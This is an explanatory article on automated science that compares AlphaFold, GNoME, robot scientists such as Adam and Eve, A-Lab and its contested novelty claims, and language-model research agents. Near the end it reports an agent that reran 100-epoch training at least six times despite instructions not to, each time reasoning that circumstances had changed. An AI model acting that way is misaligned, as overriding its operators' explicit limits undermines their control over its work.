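# Autonomous scientific research by language-model agents, compared with predictive models and automated laboratories

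## What predictive models do in science, and what they leave to people

Research agents are systems in which a large language model carries out scientific research without step-by-step direction. They search the literature, propose hypotheses, run experiments, interpret the results and choose what to do next. Two older kinds of automation do much less. A predictive model such as AlphaFold takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts its three-dimensional shape. A laboratory robot on a set protocol pipettes, heats and measures in an order that people wrote beforehand. Unlike either of these, an agent decides which question to test next, and it may use both in its research.

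A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore answer questions, write programs and follow instructions. An agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result in order to reach a goal. A tool is anything the agent can call, such as a database, a program, a predictive model or an instrument. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimentally measured protein structures, is one example. RCSB PDB's *Announcing a New Beta MCP Server* (2026) describes a trial service, released in October 2026, that connects agents to the archive through an open standard, so that they can look up an entry instead of relying on what the language model learned in training. The trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, actions and observations. In a closed loop, the result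 of one experiment determines the next without a person deciding.

Splitting research into eight stages helps show what a machine did and what people did: choosing a question, reviewing the literature, forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, executing it, analysing the data, revising the hypothesis and writing up the work. Real projects constantly return to earlier stages, and the divisions are a matter of convenience. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses four stages.

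### One AlphaFold prediction, from input to output

A predictive model is a function with a great many adjustable numbers inside it. People collect N examples, each an input xᵢ paired with its correct output yᵢ, and pick a loss L, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct one. Training then looks for the function M* with the lowest average loss on those examples:

M* = arg min (1/N) Σᵢ L(M(xᵢ), yᵢ)

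People also choose the class of functions M over which the minimum is taken. Wei and colleagues call the resulting model a "computational oracle". It returns an output for each new input but cannot act on that output.

In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict a protein's structure from its sequence of amino acids, which biochemists call residues when they are linked in a chain. The correct outputs were experimentally measured structures from Protein Data Bank entries released by 30 April 2018. The main loss aligns the predicted position and orientation of one residue with the true ones, measures how far every predicted atom then lies from its true position, and caps the largest errors. The calculation repeats for each of the remaining residues. To get more training examples, the team used a first version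 of the network to predict structures for about 356,000 further sequences and kept the confident predictions. The final version drew three quarters of its training examples from those predictions.

For a protein of 384 residues, the user supplies a string of 384 letters. Standard search programs scan databases with billions of sequences for the protein's evolutionary relatives and arrange them in an alignment, with one relative per row. Much of the information is in this alignment, because if two positions in the chain tend to mutate together across species, the two residues probably touch in the folded protein. If a relative already has a measured structure, that structure can also be used as input.

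The network turns this material into two tables. One has a row for each sequence and a column for each residue. The other has a cell for each pair of residues and comes to encode their relative positions. Forty-eight successive blocks update each table using the other. They process the pairs in triangles because the distances among any three residues have to be consistent in space. Another module treats each residue as a rigid piece that can move independently. All 384 pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module shifts and turns them until they form a folded chain. The network then feeds its result back in and repeats the process several times.

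AlphaFold outputs the coordinates of every atom except the hydrogens, with a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each residue. Jumper and colleagues ran five separately trained versions and kept the prediction with the highest confidence score. One version takes about a minute on a single graphics processor for a protein of this size, not counting the database search. The person who entered the sequence still has to judge whether the protein was worth studying and what its shape means for a disease or a drug.

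That minute replaces work that can take months or years at the bench. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) noted that decades of experiments had yielded structures for only 17 percent of the residues in human proteins. By September 2026, Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offered more than 260 million predictions, free to use. FEBS Network's *AlphaFold five years on* reports more than 3 million users in more than 190 countries. The work on AlphaFold earned a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Experimenters use the predictions in their own investigations, for instance to interpret blurred maps from electron microscopes.

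Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold's accuracy falls substantially when the alignment holds fewer than about 30 related sequences, and that the model does much worse on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with other, different proteins. Biohub (2026) has since released ESMFold2, an open model for proteins and their complexes, along with an atlas of predictions that goes far beyond AlphaFold's coverage (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*). Isomorphic Labs announced in February 2026 that its drug-design system more than doubles the accuracy of AlphaFold 3, a later version that also handles small molecules, on a hard test of how drug-like molecules sit in proteins. As structure predictors, all of these systems still take a description of molecules and return a structure.

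### GNoME and the meaning of "new"

Materials science has a counterpart in GNoME, a family of neural networks from Google DeepMind that predict a crystal's total energy. This energy helps determine whether the crystal is stable, because a compound tends to fall apart if a mixture of other compounds made of the same elements has lower energy. The lowest-energy compounds form a boundary that chemists call the convex hull, and in computational work they count a crystal as stable if it lies on that boundary.

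Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, generated more than a billion candidate structures, largely by swapping elements in known crystals, and used GNoME to filter out most of them. They computed the energy of the rest with density functional theory, a slower approximation from quantum mechanics. Over six rounds, they used the results to check GNoME's predictions and train it further. The share of its selected structures that proved stable in the slower calculation rose from under 6 percent to over 80 percent, and the typical error in predicted energy fell to 11 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. The process produced 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to the materials in earlier databases, of which 381,000 remained stable when the new structures were also compared with one another. Experimenters working independently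 had meanwhile made 736 of the predicted structures.

Merchant and colleagues described this as an order-of-magnitude expansion in the stable materials known to humanity. Two materials chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), examined the database in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. More than 18,000 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that exist only in minute quantities, and another 23,500 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together, these entries make up about 11 percent of the database.

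Cheetham and Seshadri's more serious objection is that GNoME lists some structures as ordered that would be disordered in a real crystal. Terbium and samarium ions have the same charge and nearly the same size, so they occupy the same positions at random. GNoME's entry for a compound of terbium, samarium, selenium and oxygen gives each metal its own positions, which makes the structure look new. If the two metals instead share positions at random, the structure is that of a known lanthanum compound. The error arises because the energy calculations apply to absolute zero and leave out entropy, which favours disorder at the temperatures where chemists make compounds. They drew ten entries at random and traced all ten to structure types in the standard database of measured crystals.

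Ten is a small sample, but Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, assessed the whole collection with their own predictive model, a classifier trained on measured crystals to recognize compositions that tend to be disordered. It estimated that 80 to 84 percent of GNoME's entries would be disordered. They consider this figure quite uncertain because GNoME's compositions lie far from the classifier's training data. The classifier also ignores one of the two main kinds of disorder, so it may undercount. The same problem has already appeared in the laboratory. A-Lab, an automated laboratory, reported making a set of predicted compounds, but *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) estimates that more than 65 percent of them lacked the predicted ordering and were more plausibly known disordered crystals.

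A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company stands by "all claims" in its paper, Silicon Republic reported. Jakob and colleagues call databases like GNoME's invaluable and note that an ordered structure still allows a rough estimate of its disordered version's properties. Both positions are tenable because the dispute has little to do with the computed energies. The 736 matches are good evidence that GNoME's ranking picks out crystals that people can make. But 381,000 is the number of structures with low computed energies, and it was people who described them as discoveries.

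### What people settle beforehand

King (2026) writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that people generally decide four things before a predictive model does anything: the problem, the form of the inputs and outputs, the training data, and the measure of success.

AlphaFold was built for a problem that was more than fifty years old. It takes a protein's sequence and returns atomic coordinates, so it cannot address a question such as which of two proteins matters more in a disease. Jumper and colleagues trained the network to give the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, which may differ from the one a protein adopts in a particular cell. Success meant placing atoms close to their measured positions.

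GNoME shows how much the fourth choice can miss. Its networks learned to predict energy, which doesn't indicate whether a crystal is a reshuffled version of a known one or whether anyone could obtain a gram of the actinium it contains. A compound could therefore score very well and still be useless. Some of the missing checks are easy to automate once somebody thinks of them. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes a geometric search for novelty that took a few seconds to find close matches among known crystals for all 43 that A-Lab had reported.

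Of the eight stages, a predictive model takes over part of the execution or the analysis. GNoME also plays a small part in design, since its output determines which candidates get the compute-intensive calculation. In both cases, people still handle the question, literature, hypothesis, revision and write-up.

### Why a predictor has a clear test and an investigation has none

Because so much is fixed in advance, a predictive model is easy to test. Researchers keep some labelled examples out of training, run the model on them, and compare its outputs with the answers.

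Protein structure prediction has an unusually strict test, a contest called CASP held every two years. The organisers use structures that experimenters have recently solved but not yet made public, so no entrant can have trained on them. In 2020, AlphaFold's median error along the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. AlphaFold clearly won, although one can argue about whether the backbone is the right thing to measure. Jumper and colleagues then tested it on 3,144 protein chains that were newer than the training data and had no close relative in it, and the median error was 1.46 ångströms.

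Such a score holds only for cases that resemble the test cases. Jakob and colleagues' disorder classifier was right for 90 percent of the measured crystals held out of its training data, but they would not guarantee the same accuracy on GNoME's more unusual compositions.

Suppose an agent spends a week investigating why a drug slows the growth of a particular kind of cell, then writes a paper. There is no known answer to check the paper against, since there would have been little reason to investigate if there were. Several things also need to be judged, because the agent may have answered a dull question correctly, answered an important one incorrectly, or reached a true conclusion from an experiment that does not support it. King describes how each step can fail separately: a simulation may implement the wrong model, a robot may issue the right command and fail physically, and flawless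 statistics may address the wrong question. A single score for the final paper does not separate these problems.

One partial solution is to set problems whose answers are already known. BACON, a program from the 1980s, recovered forms of well-known scientific laws from numerical data, and anyone could check the results. But a rediscovered law is not a new discovery, and the people who prepare the data have already decided which quantities matter. Mathematics comes closer to an exception, because a computer can check every step of a new proof, though not whether the theorem was worth proving. For the empirical sciences, King asks for separate measures of novelty, correctness, autonomy and significance, and for results that independent laboratories can reproduce. These requests are sensible, but meeting them is slow, and the work has to start again with each finding, whereas CASP could rank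 146 entries on the same set of proteins.

### King's four classes

King sorts the field into four classes. The first, predictive AI, includes AlphaFold. Agentic systems, built on language models, plan and carry out research in many steps, mostly on a computer. One example is The AI Scientist, which goes from an idea through code and analysis to a finished manuscript. Self-driving laboratories choose and run physical experiments and learn from the results, within a domain set by people. Integrated AI scientists are meant to carry out the whole research cycle by generating hypotheses, testing them by experiment and revising the hypotheses based on the results.

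King's example of the last class is Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s using formal logic and no language model. King led the group that built Adam, which may have influenced his decision to rank it at the top, but his reasoning is consistent. Adam ran the full cycle on real yeast, though in a very narrow domain. A system that writes papers without running experiments may cover far more subjects and still leave out part of the cycle.

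The classes overlap, as King acknowledges. Coscientist, a chemistry system, counts as agentic because a language model does the planning, but it also controls laboratory hardware. GNoME was built as a predictor, but its rounds of prediction, calculation and retraining resemble the work of a self-driving laboratory, with a computation in place of the experiment. Self-driving laboratories increasingly use language-model agents to handle their software and protocols. King thinks this calls for a higher standard of reliability, because a wrong command to an instrument can ruin a scarce sample or hurt someone, whereas a false sentence in a report is a nuisance.

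## How automated laboratories carry out and choose experiments

### Scripts and cloud laboratories

Most laboratory robots perform scripted automation and do not choose experiments. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how, in this kind of automation, a scientist sets up the sequence of steps, the system runs it, and the scientist analyses the results.

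A protocol for a laboratory robot has to specify details that a technician would decide while working. "Mix the samples" becomes an instruction to run a particular shaker at a certain speed for a certain time. Drug screening is a typical use. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes Eve, a robot with one mode that consists entirely of following such a protocol. A dispenser moves the same volume of each compound from its well in a storage plate to a well in a test plate. A second machine adds the same volume of yeast to every well, and the plates go into a shaking incubator. Every 90 minutes, a robot takes them out and measures their fluorescence.

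Eve takes many readings while it does this, including the bar code on every plate. The readings go into a database, but no instruction uses them to choose the next compound. Even if the twelfth compound gives a strong result, the thirteenth is still the one in the next well. Scripts can contain small rules that adjust a step without changing the list of experiments, such as one that calculates how much ethanol to add from the weight and density of the powders in a mixture.

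A cloud laboratory sells scripted automation as a remote service. Customers write and submit a protocol, staff load the materials and carry plates between machines, and the customers receive the data online. The customers still make every scientific decision. Emerald Cloud Lab, one of the first cloud laboratories, started in 2014. In *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology*, Jessop-Fabre and Sonnenschein (2019) group cloud laboratories with biofoundries, which are automated facilities for engineering organisms, because both carry out a human operator's instructions.

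### Adam and the missing yeast genes

Machines chose experiments long before language models existed. According to King, an AI system first controlled laboratory equipment directly in 1990, in work by Jan Żytkow and colleagues. Adam, a robot that King's group built to experiment on yeast, started running at the end of 2005.

Adam looked for the yeast genes that encode certain enzymes. Biologists knew these enzymes must exist because yeast carries out the reactions that need them, but they didn't know which genes were responsible. Adam's software contained a model of yeast metabolism written as statements in formal logic. It searched the model for enzymes without a known gene, looked up genes that encode the same enzymes in other organisms, and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis, such as "gene YBR166C encodes the enzyme with class number 1.1.1.25".

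Adam used the model to deduce a testable prediction from each hypothesis. If a gene encodes a particular enzyme, a yeast strain without that gene should grow differently when given a certain compound as a nutrient. Adam compared the strain with normal yeast, growing both with and without the compound. All four combinations are necessary to separate the effect of the missing gene from the compound's effect on all yeast. Three robotic arms moved plates between a freezer, incubators and instruments that measured the cloudiness of each well, a proxy for how much yeast it held. Adam could start about a thousand experiments a day, each typically lasting four days, and *Representation of research hypotheses* reports a capacity of more than 200,000 observations a day.

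An experiment helps to decide between two hypotheses only if they predict different results. Take an invented case in which two genes are equally likely candidates for an enzyme. If gene 1 is the right one, a strain without it should recover on a certain compound with probability 0.9, and if gene 2 is the right one, with probability 0.2. The strain recovers. By Bayes' rule, the probability of gene 1 rises from 0.5 to

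(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

If both hypotheses had predicted recovery with the same probability, the figure would have stayed at 0.5 and the four days of incubation would not have helped distinguish them. Experiments also differ in price. In early work on the pathway that makes aromatic amino acids, Adam chose experiments to minimise the total cost of identifying all the genes, according to *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*. That work rediscovered links between genes and enzymes that biologists already knew.

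Sparkes and colleagues report that Adam's new findings came later, when it generated 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, tested all 20 and confirmed 12. People verified three of the 12 with conventional manual experiments, and a closer search of the literature found evidence for another six. That evidence makes the six conclusions more credible but somewhat less new.

Adam also wrongly concluded that gene YIL033C encodes a glutaminase, after tests with 11 compounds gave the growth pattern that this hypothesis predicted. The gene encodes part of a protein kinase, a kind of enzyme that regulates others, and this could explain the same pattern, although the gene may also encode a glutaminase. Adam's model of metabolism did not include control by kinases. Bayes' rule can only move probability among the hypotheses on the list, so no choice of experiment within that model could have revealed the kinase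 explanation.

King's group has continued to study yeast, most recently in Bjurström, Gower and colleagues' *Investigating uncharacterised genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using robot scientists* (2026). *Genesis* (Tiukova, Brunnsåker and colleagues, 2024) describes the group's planned successor to Adam and Eve, which is meant to run a thousand cycles of hypothesis and experiment a day. When the paper was written, 12 of the system's planned total of about a thousand miniature growth chambers were working.

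### Eve and the search for malaria drugs

The robot Eve has three modes. In the first, which is scripted, it screens a random part of its compound library. In the second, it retests the promising compounds several times at different doses to weed out false positives. In the third, an algorithm chooses which compounds to test.

People designed the test itself. Malaria parasites, yeast and humans all need an enzyme called DHFR. Williams and colleagues replaced the yeast's own DHFR gene with the version from the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax* in one strain, a drug-resistant version from the parasite in a second, and the human version in a third. A good candidate drug stops the first two strains from growing without affecting the third. Each test of this kind took about a month of one person's work and $15,000 to engineer.

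In the third mode, Eve fits a model that predicts a compound's activity from its structure and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Eve then picks 64 untested compounds that combine high predicted activity with high uncertainty, tests them, adds the results to the data and fits the model again. Medicinal chemists would normally synthesise new molecules at this point, but Eve could not, so it chose from the rest of its library.

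Eve's best-known results concern existing drugs. TNP-470, which researchers had investigated as a cancer treatment, inhibits the parasite's DHFR at a thousandth of the dose needed to inhibit the human enzyme. Earlier work had shown that the compound acts on another malaria parasite through a different target, so only its action on DHFR was new. Tiukova and colleagues consider triclosan, an antimicrobial ingredient of toothpaste, the more important find. It blocks both the ordinary and the drug-resistant forms of DHFR in two species of malaria parasite.

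Williams and colleagues ran their screens of about 1,600 approved drugs in the first two modes, so the TNP-470 finding seems to owe more to a clever test and a fast robot than to the algorithm that selects compounds. To support the third mode, they modelled the costs of drug screening and found that selecting compounds intelligently beats testing the whole library. That argument is reasonable, though it rests on a calculation rather than on a drug that the algorithm found.

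### Bayesian optimisation

Eve's selection rule is an instance of Bayesian optimisation, the usual way for a self-driving laboratory to choose its next experiment. People define a fixed set X of possible experiments and a quantity to maximise, such as the yield of a reaction. After each result, a statistical model estimates that quantity for every member of X. It also estimates the uncertainty, which is small for experiments that resemble ones already done and large for those that do not. A formula combines the two into a score, and the laboratory runs the experiment with the highest score:

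next x = arg max (over x in X) of score(x, data so far)

A common score is the predicted value plus a multiple of its standard deviation:

score(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x)

Here μ is the prediction, σ the standard deviation, and κ a number that people set.

Suppose a chemist wants the best yield from a reaction and can choose among 4 ligands (molecules that attach to a metal catalyst and adjust its behavior), 3 solvents and 5 temperatures, which gives 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 possible conditions. After a few runs, these are the two leading candidates:

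| Condition | Predicted yield (%) | Standard deviation | Prediction + 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 5 | 72 |
| B | 55 | 12 | 79 |

Ranking by prediction alone puts A first, but the score with κ = 2 puts B first, because the prediction for B is so uncertain that its yield could plausibly be much higher. Suppose that B then yields 51 percent and its standard deviation drops to 2. Its score falls to about 55, so A is tested next. The run on B also lowers the uncertainty for similar conditions, such as the same ligand and solvent at a slightly different temperature.

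The choice depends on κ. At κ = 1 the two conditions tie at 67, and any lower value favours A. Raising κ shifts the laboratory from refining what already works to exploring unfamiliar conditions. The method also relies on sensible estimates of uncertainty. If the model underestimates the uncertainty in a barely sampled region, the region's score will be too low, the laboratory will avoid it, and later data may never reveal the mistake.

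A robot could run all 60 conditions. Two more variables with ten settings each would raise the number to 6,000, enough to make selecting experiments worthwhile. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a review of the field, lists a 2021 project in which a company's control system remotely operated a government laboratory's robots to optimise a test of enzyme activity. Bayesian optimisation needed to try only 7 percent of the possible combinations. NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (2026) describes a more recent system that searches hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions.

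The optimiser does not need a hypothesis in Adam's sense. It can find that condition B is best without any explanation of why, which may be enough for a manufacturer who wants a higher yield. Tiukova and colleagues describe the other closed-loop systems they know of as "simple input/output black-box optimisation".

### A-Lab's recipes for new powders

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders by mixing solid ingredients and baking them. Powders are difficult for robots to handle because they differ in density, hardness and how they flow. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave A-Lab a list of crystals that calculations predicted to be stable and had it search for a working recipe for each.

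The list came from a database of computed crystals called the Materials Project. The team kept entries that had no counterpart in the standard database of measured crystals and were expected to survive in air. They left out materials containing radioactive, toxic or very rare elements. From the 146 candidates, they picked 58 whose ingredients were easy to get. A later correction reduced this to 57.

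For each target, one model proposed up to five sets of ingredients by analogy with 33,343 published recipes, and a second proposed a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and took an X-ray diffraction pattern. Each kind of crystal produces peaks at characteristic angles, so a mixture produces overlapping sets of peaks. A neural network identified the crystals present, and a program then estimated their proportions by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts the details of a proposed structure until the pattern calculated from it fits the measured one.

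If the target made up more than half of the powder, A-Lab stopped. Otherwise, an algorithm called ARROWS3 proposed another recipe, using two ideas from chemistry rather than a general-purpose score. Solids tend to react two at a time, and a recipe will stall if it first forms intermediate compounds so stable that little energy remains to drive the final step. One target, CaFe₂P₂O₉, formed poorly because two intermediates left only 8 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom for that step. ARROWS3 found a route through a different intermediate that left 77 thousandths, and the yield rose by about 70 percent. The algorithm also recorded which pairs of compounds had reacted, so it could skip recipes that would stall in the same way. For some targets, this cut the number of recipes worth trying by up to 80 percent.

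A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days. The original paper reported 41 new compounds out of 58 targets, a success rate of 71 percent. The corrected figure is 36 out of 57, or 63 percent. The robots made 30 of those 36 using the first recipes, which were based on the literature. The closed loop produced the other six and improved the yields of three others.

### Were the compounds new?

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, raised objections on social media within days of the paper's publication. He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University for a full analysis, published as Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They examined 43 compounds, including two that the original paper counted but people had finished by hand, and concluded that none was new.

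They concentrated on the 36 samples that the original paper had classed as full successes. (The corrected total is also 36, but it covers a different set of samples.) In 24 cases, they saw no evidence that the atoms had taken up the predicted ordered positions, and a disordered version of the compound was already known. In 18, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one too poorly to prove anything. In eight, the team had fitted a different structure from the one it set out to make. Three samples were compounds that other chemists had already reported. Many samples had more than one problem, and only CaFe₂P₂O₉ had none.

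In the predicted crystal of Mg₃NiO₄, for example, magnesium and nickel each have their own positions. This ordering should produce extra peaks in the diffraction pattern, including one near 21 degrees, but the measured pattern has no peak there. The spacing of the atoms also matches the spacing expected for a random mixture of three parts magnesium oxide to one part nickel oxide, a material chemists have studied for years.

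Other cases are harder because X-rays cannot reliably distinguish the possible structures. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost identically because they have nearly the same number of electrons, so an ordered crystal of lead, tin, antimony and oxygen gives nearly the same pattern as a disordered one. Leeman and colleagues argue that the disordered crystal is the better explanation in such a case because it is already known, so there is no need to propose a new material.

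Their reanalysis is limited because they had to reconstruct the measurements from published plots, and they do not claim their fits are definitive. But the burden of proof lies with whoever announces a new material, and A-Lab's software mostly checked whether the target could explain the pattern, without seriously searching for known compounds that could explain it as well.

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with further data that he said confirmed the syntheses. Chemistry World (2024) reported that he wrote, "We have no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement," and added that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do by itself. This is a fair description of the experiment, but it doesn't support the claim that the materials were new, which depends on what the powders were, regardless of who analysed them.

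Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal *Author Correction* about two years later. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They had reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers had checked the work. The reanalysis confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. They removed one further compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. The one-line summary in the article's PubMed Central copy still refers to 41 novel compounds.

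The correction settles the question of novelty in the critics' favour. The two sides still disagree about identification more than the figure of 36 suggests. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it gives either the ordered crystal or a partly disordered version of it, so a well-known disordered crystal can count as a success. They add that many samples contain prominent by-products. A-Lab showed that a machine can often make a compound of a requested composition and general structure from scratch, which is useful to anyone with many candidates to try, but it did not discover dozens of materials.

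### Jammed racks and sleeping students

A-Lab is still running. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that it now works about a hundred times faster than a human researcher, while people refine the machines and decide the direction of the research. If a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out at night, the work stops. A graduate student then gets an email and a Slack message, logs in remotely, checks the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem. In the early days, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could press its start button.

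A-Lab was autonomous in the sense that nobody had to choose the next recipe. People still loaded the ingredients before each campaign and cleaned the X-ray sample holders when clean ones ran out. The lab's stations had an average exception rate of about 3.9 percent over a year and a half, according to the original paper.

An automated laboratory can use the results of one experiment to choose the next, yet lack feedback while each experiment is running. In most self-driving laboratories, according to Chemspeed's *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026), robots handle objects without detecting or correcting errors as they happen. An arm may go to where a vial should be and close its gripper whether or not the vial is there. LIRA adds a model that interprets camera images, so the robot can locate an object and inspect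 the result of a movement.

A jammed rack stops the machine, but the misread diffraction patterns in 2023 set off no alarm, and the robots carried on to the next sample. The errors went unnoticed until chemists outside the project found them. The 3.9 percent does not include errors of this kind.

### What people fix in advance

Before a self-driving laboratory starts, people decide which experiments it may choose from, what counts as a good result and how to measure it. Each of these decisions limits what the algorithm can find, however well it chooses experiments.

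A-Lab's algorithm could vary the ingredients and the temperature, but it had no option to regrind a half-reacted powder and reheat it, which is a standard technique when solids react slowly. Slow reactions hindered 11 of the 17 targets that A-Lab failed to make. When the researchers reground some of the products themselves and heated them to higher temperatures, they obtained two more compounds.

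The objective can also be too narrow. Eve looked for compounds that stopped yeast with a parasite's enzyme from growing but did not stop yeast with the human version. Williams and colleagues warn that such a compound could still poison human cells in another way, so a high score only justifies further tests. A-Lab's goal was for the desired compound to make up more than half the powder, whether or not anyone had made that compound before.

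Adam recorded only growth, which a kinase and a glutaminase can affect in the same way. A-Lab recorded X-ray patterns, which look nearly the same whether or not tin and antimony occupy separate positions. More experiments of the same kind would not have resolved either ambiguity. Someone had to recognise that the instrument was the problem and use a different one.

Bai, Zhao and colleagues note in *Self-Building Labs* that self-driving laboratories work with the capabilities they already have, and that adding new ones generally takes specialist engineering. The team has begun to use software agents for this engineering. For one synthesis of quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow under light, their system developed the robot's routines for handling liquids, sealing containers and taking optical measurements, while researchers set the goals and approved the plans.

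## How a language-model agent decides the next step

A research agent starts from a goal and a set of tools, and it can combine the tools in ways that nobody listed beforehand. A-Lab, by contrast, could not regrind a half-reacted powder because nobody had included regrinding among its options. The base model, which is the language model inside the agent, proposes each step. The scaffold, which is the software around the base model, carries out the step and reports the result.

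### One turn of the loop

Suppose a chemist gives an agent the reaction with 60 possible conditions and asks for the best yield in at most 30 runs. The scaffold assembles a text containing this goal, a description of each tool, and the history of earlier actions and their results. The base model continues the text, usually with some reasoning and then a request in a set format, for instance to run the reaction with the second ligand in the first solvent at 80 degrees. The scaffold parses the request, checks that the agent has permission to make it, and passes it to the robot. When the measurement comes back, the scaffold adds it to the history as an observation, and the next turn begins. The loop ends when the base model submits an answer or the budget runs out.

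*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave this loop its best-known early form. The model answered questions with the help of Wikipedia, and could search for a page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. It could also write "thoughts", which changed nothing outside the text but were added to the history and so influenced later actions. Yao and colleagues labelled 200 attempts by hand, half of them failures. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56 percent of failures when the model reasoned without looking anything up, and for none when it used the loop. But reasoning errors rose from 16 to 47 percent of failures with the loop, partly because the model sometimes got stuck repeating the same steps. Useless search results caused another 23 percent.

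The base model's weights normally stay the same from turn to turn, so whatever an agent learns during a project is stored in its history or its files. That information can affect the next action only if the scaffold includes it in the base model's input.

The history is also an incomplete picture of the world. *Aviary* (Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues, 2024), a set of training environments for scientific agents, distinguishes the state of an environment from what an agent observes of it. When an agent runs a program, the state includes the files, software versions and hardware, but the agent receives only what the program prints. In the chemistry example, the agent receives a measurement and has to infer what is in the flask.

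### Planning, tools and memory

An agent can write a full plan and follow it, decide one step at a time, or develop several lines of reasoning and drop the weaker ones. Most research agents mix these methods and revise the plan as results arrive. These agents often settle on an approach too early. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 two questions from unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. One agent set aside 42 hours to explore three methods. A quick test of the first gave some positive results, so the agent dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours based on small tests. It never changed its approach again, though it had 110 hours left before its original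 deadline.

A single bad result can have a similar effect. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, a 2026 case study, describes an agent that became cautious after its first bold experiment failed. The caution reinforced itself, perhaps because the agent reread a record of the failure before every decision. The agent needed outside prompting to stop being so cautious.

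When a tool crashes and returns an error message, current agents are fairly good at reading the message and fixing the problem. It is worse when a call appears to work but gives a wrong result. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, note that agents must convert molecules between formats, such as a line of text for a database search and a set of coordinates for a simulation. A conversion can lose the information that distinguishes a molecule from its mirror image. The output is then still a valid molecule, but a different one, and a loss in the third of ten cycles corrupts all the later ones. Agents also misread what a tool is doing. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* mistook queued jobs for running ones, and sometimes treated its turn as finished when it had only submitted a job. The researchers could fix these faults,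 almost always by editing the instructions, but only after each had appeared.

A base model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long project the scaffold has to summarise or drop older parts of the history and keep notes elsewhere for the agent to consult. For *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) spent twelve weeks running agents on two parts of Amazon's book-recommendation system. The agents changed a program or its settings, trained a model and kept the changes that raised a score. One agent had instructions not to test training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) again because it gave poor results. The agent tested it anyway at least six times over several runs, each time reasoning that the circumstances had changed.

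The agent therefore had the lesson available but did not act on it. *Sibyl-AutoResearch* (2026) describes a related fault in systems with several roles, where one part can restate a past failure while the part that plans the next experiment does not change its approach. Agents can also rely too much on their notes, so a mistaken note from the first week can shape an experiment in the third. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that an agent implicitly reasserts a remembered finding when it reuses it, and that developers have automated this reuse faster than the checks that would justify it.

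### Criticism and the division of work

Many scaffolds include a critic, which may be the same base model with different instructions or a different model. In one of the two Amazon systems, the scaffold calls the critic only when the best score has risen by less than 8 percent over five experiments. The critic reads the history and writes a directive of two to five sentences. After one such stall, it wrote that the problem was how the program represented its input, and told the agent to describe each book by the other books customers bought with it.

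The score is the share of cases in which a customer's next purchase appears among six recommendations. It rose from 5.48 to 5.98 percent within three experiments of the directive and later peaked at 6.90 percent. Engineers had reached 3.79 percent after four weeks of manual work. Chandran and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no controlled comparison, so some of the gain may have come from doing more experiments. Still, the jump followed five experiments with diminishing returns, and the agent had shown no sign of changing direction on its own.

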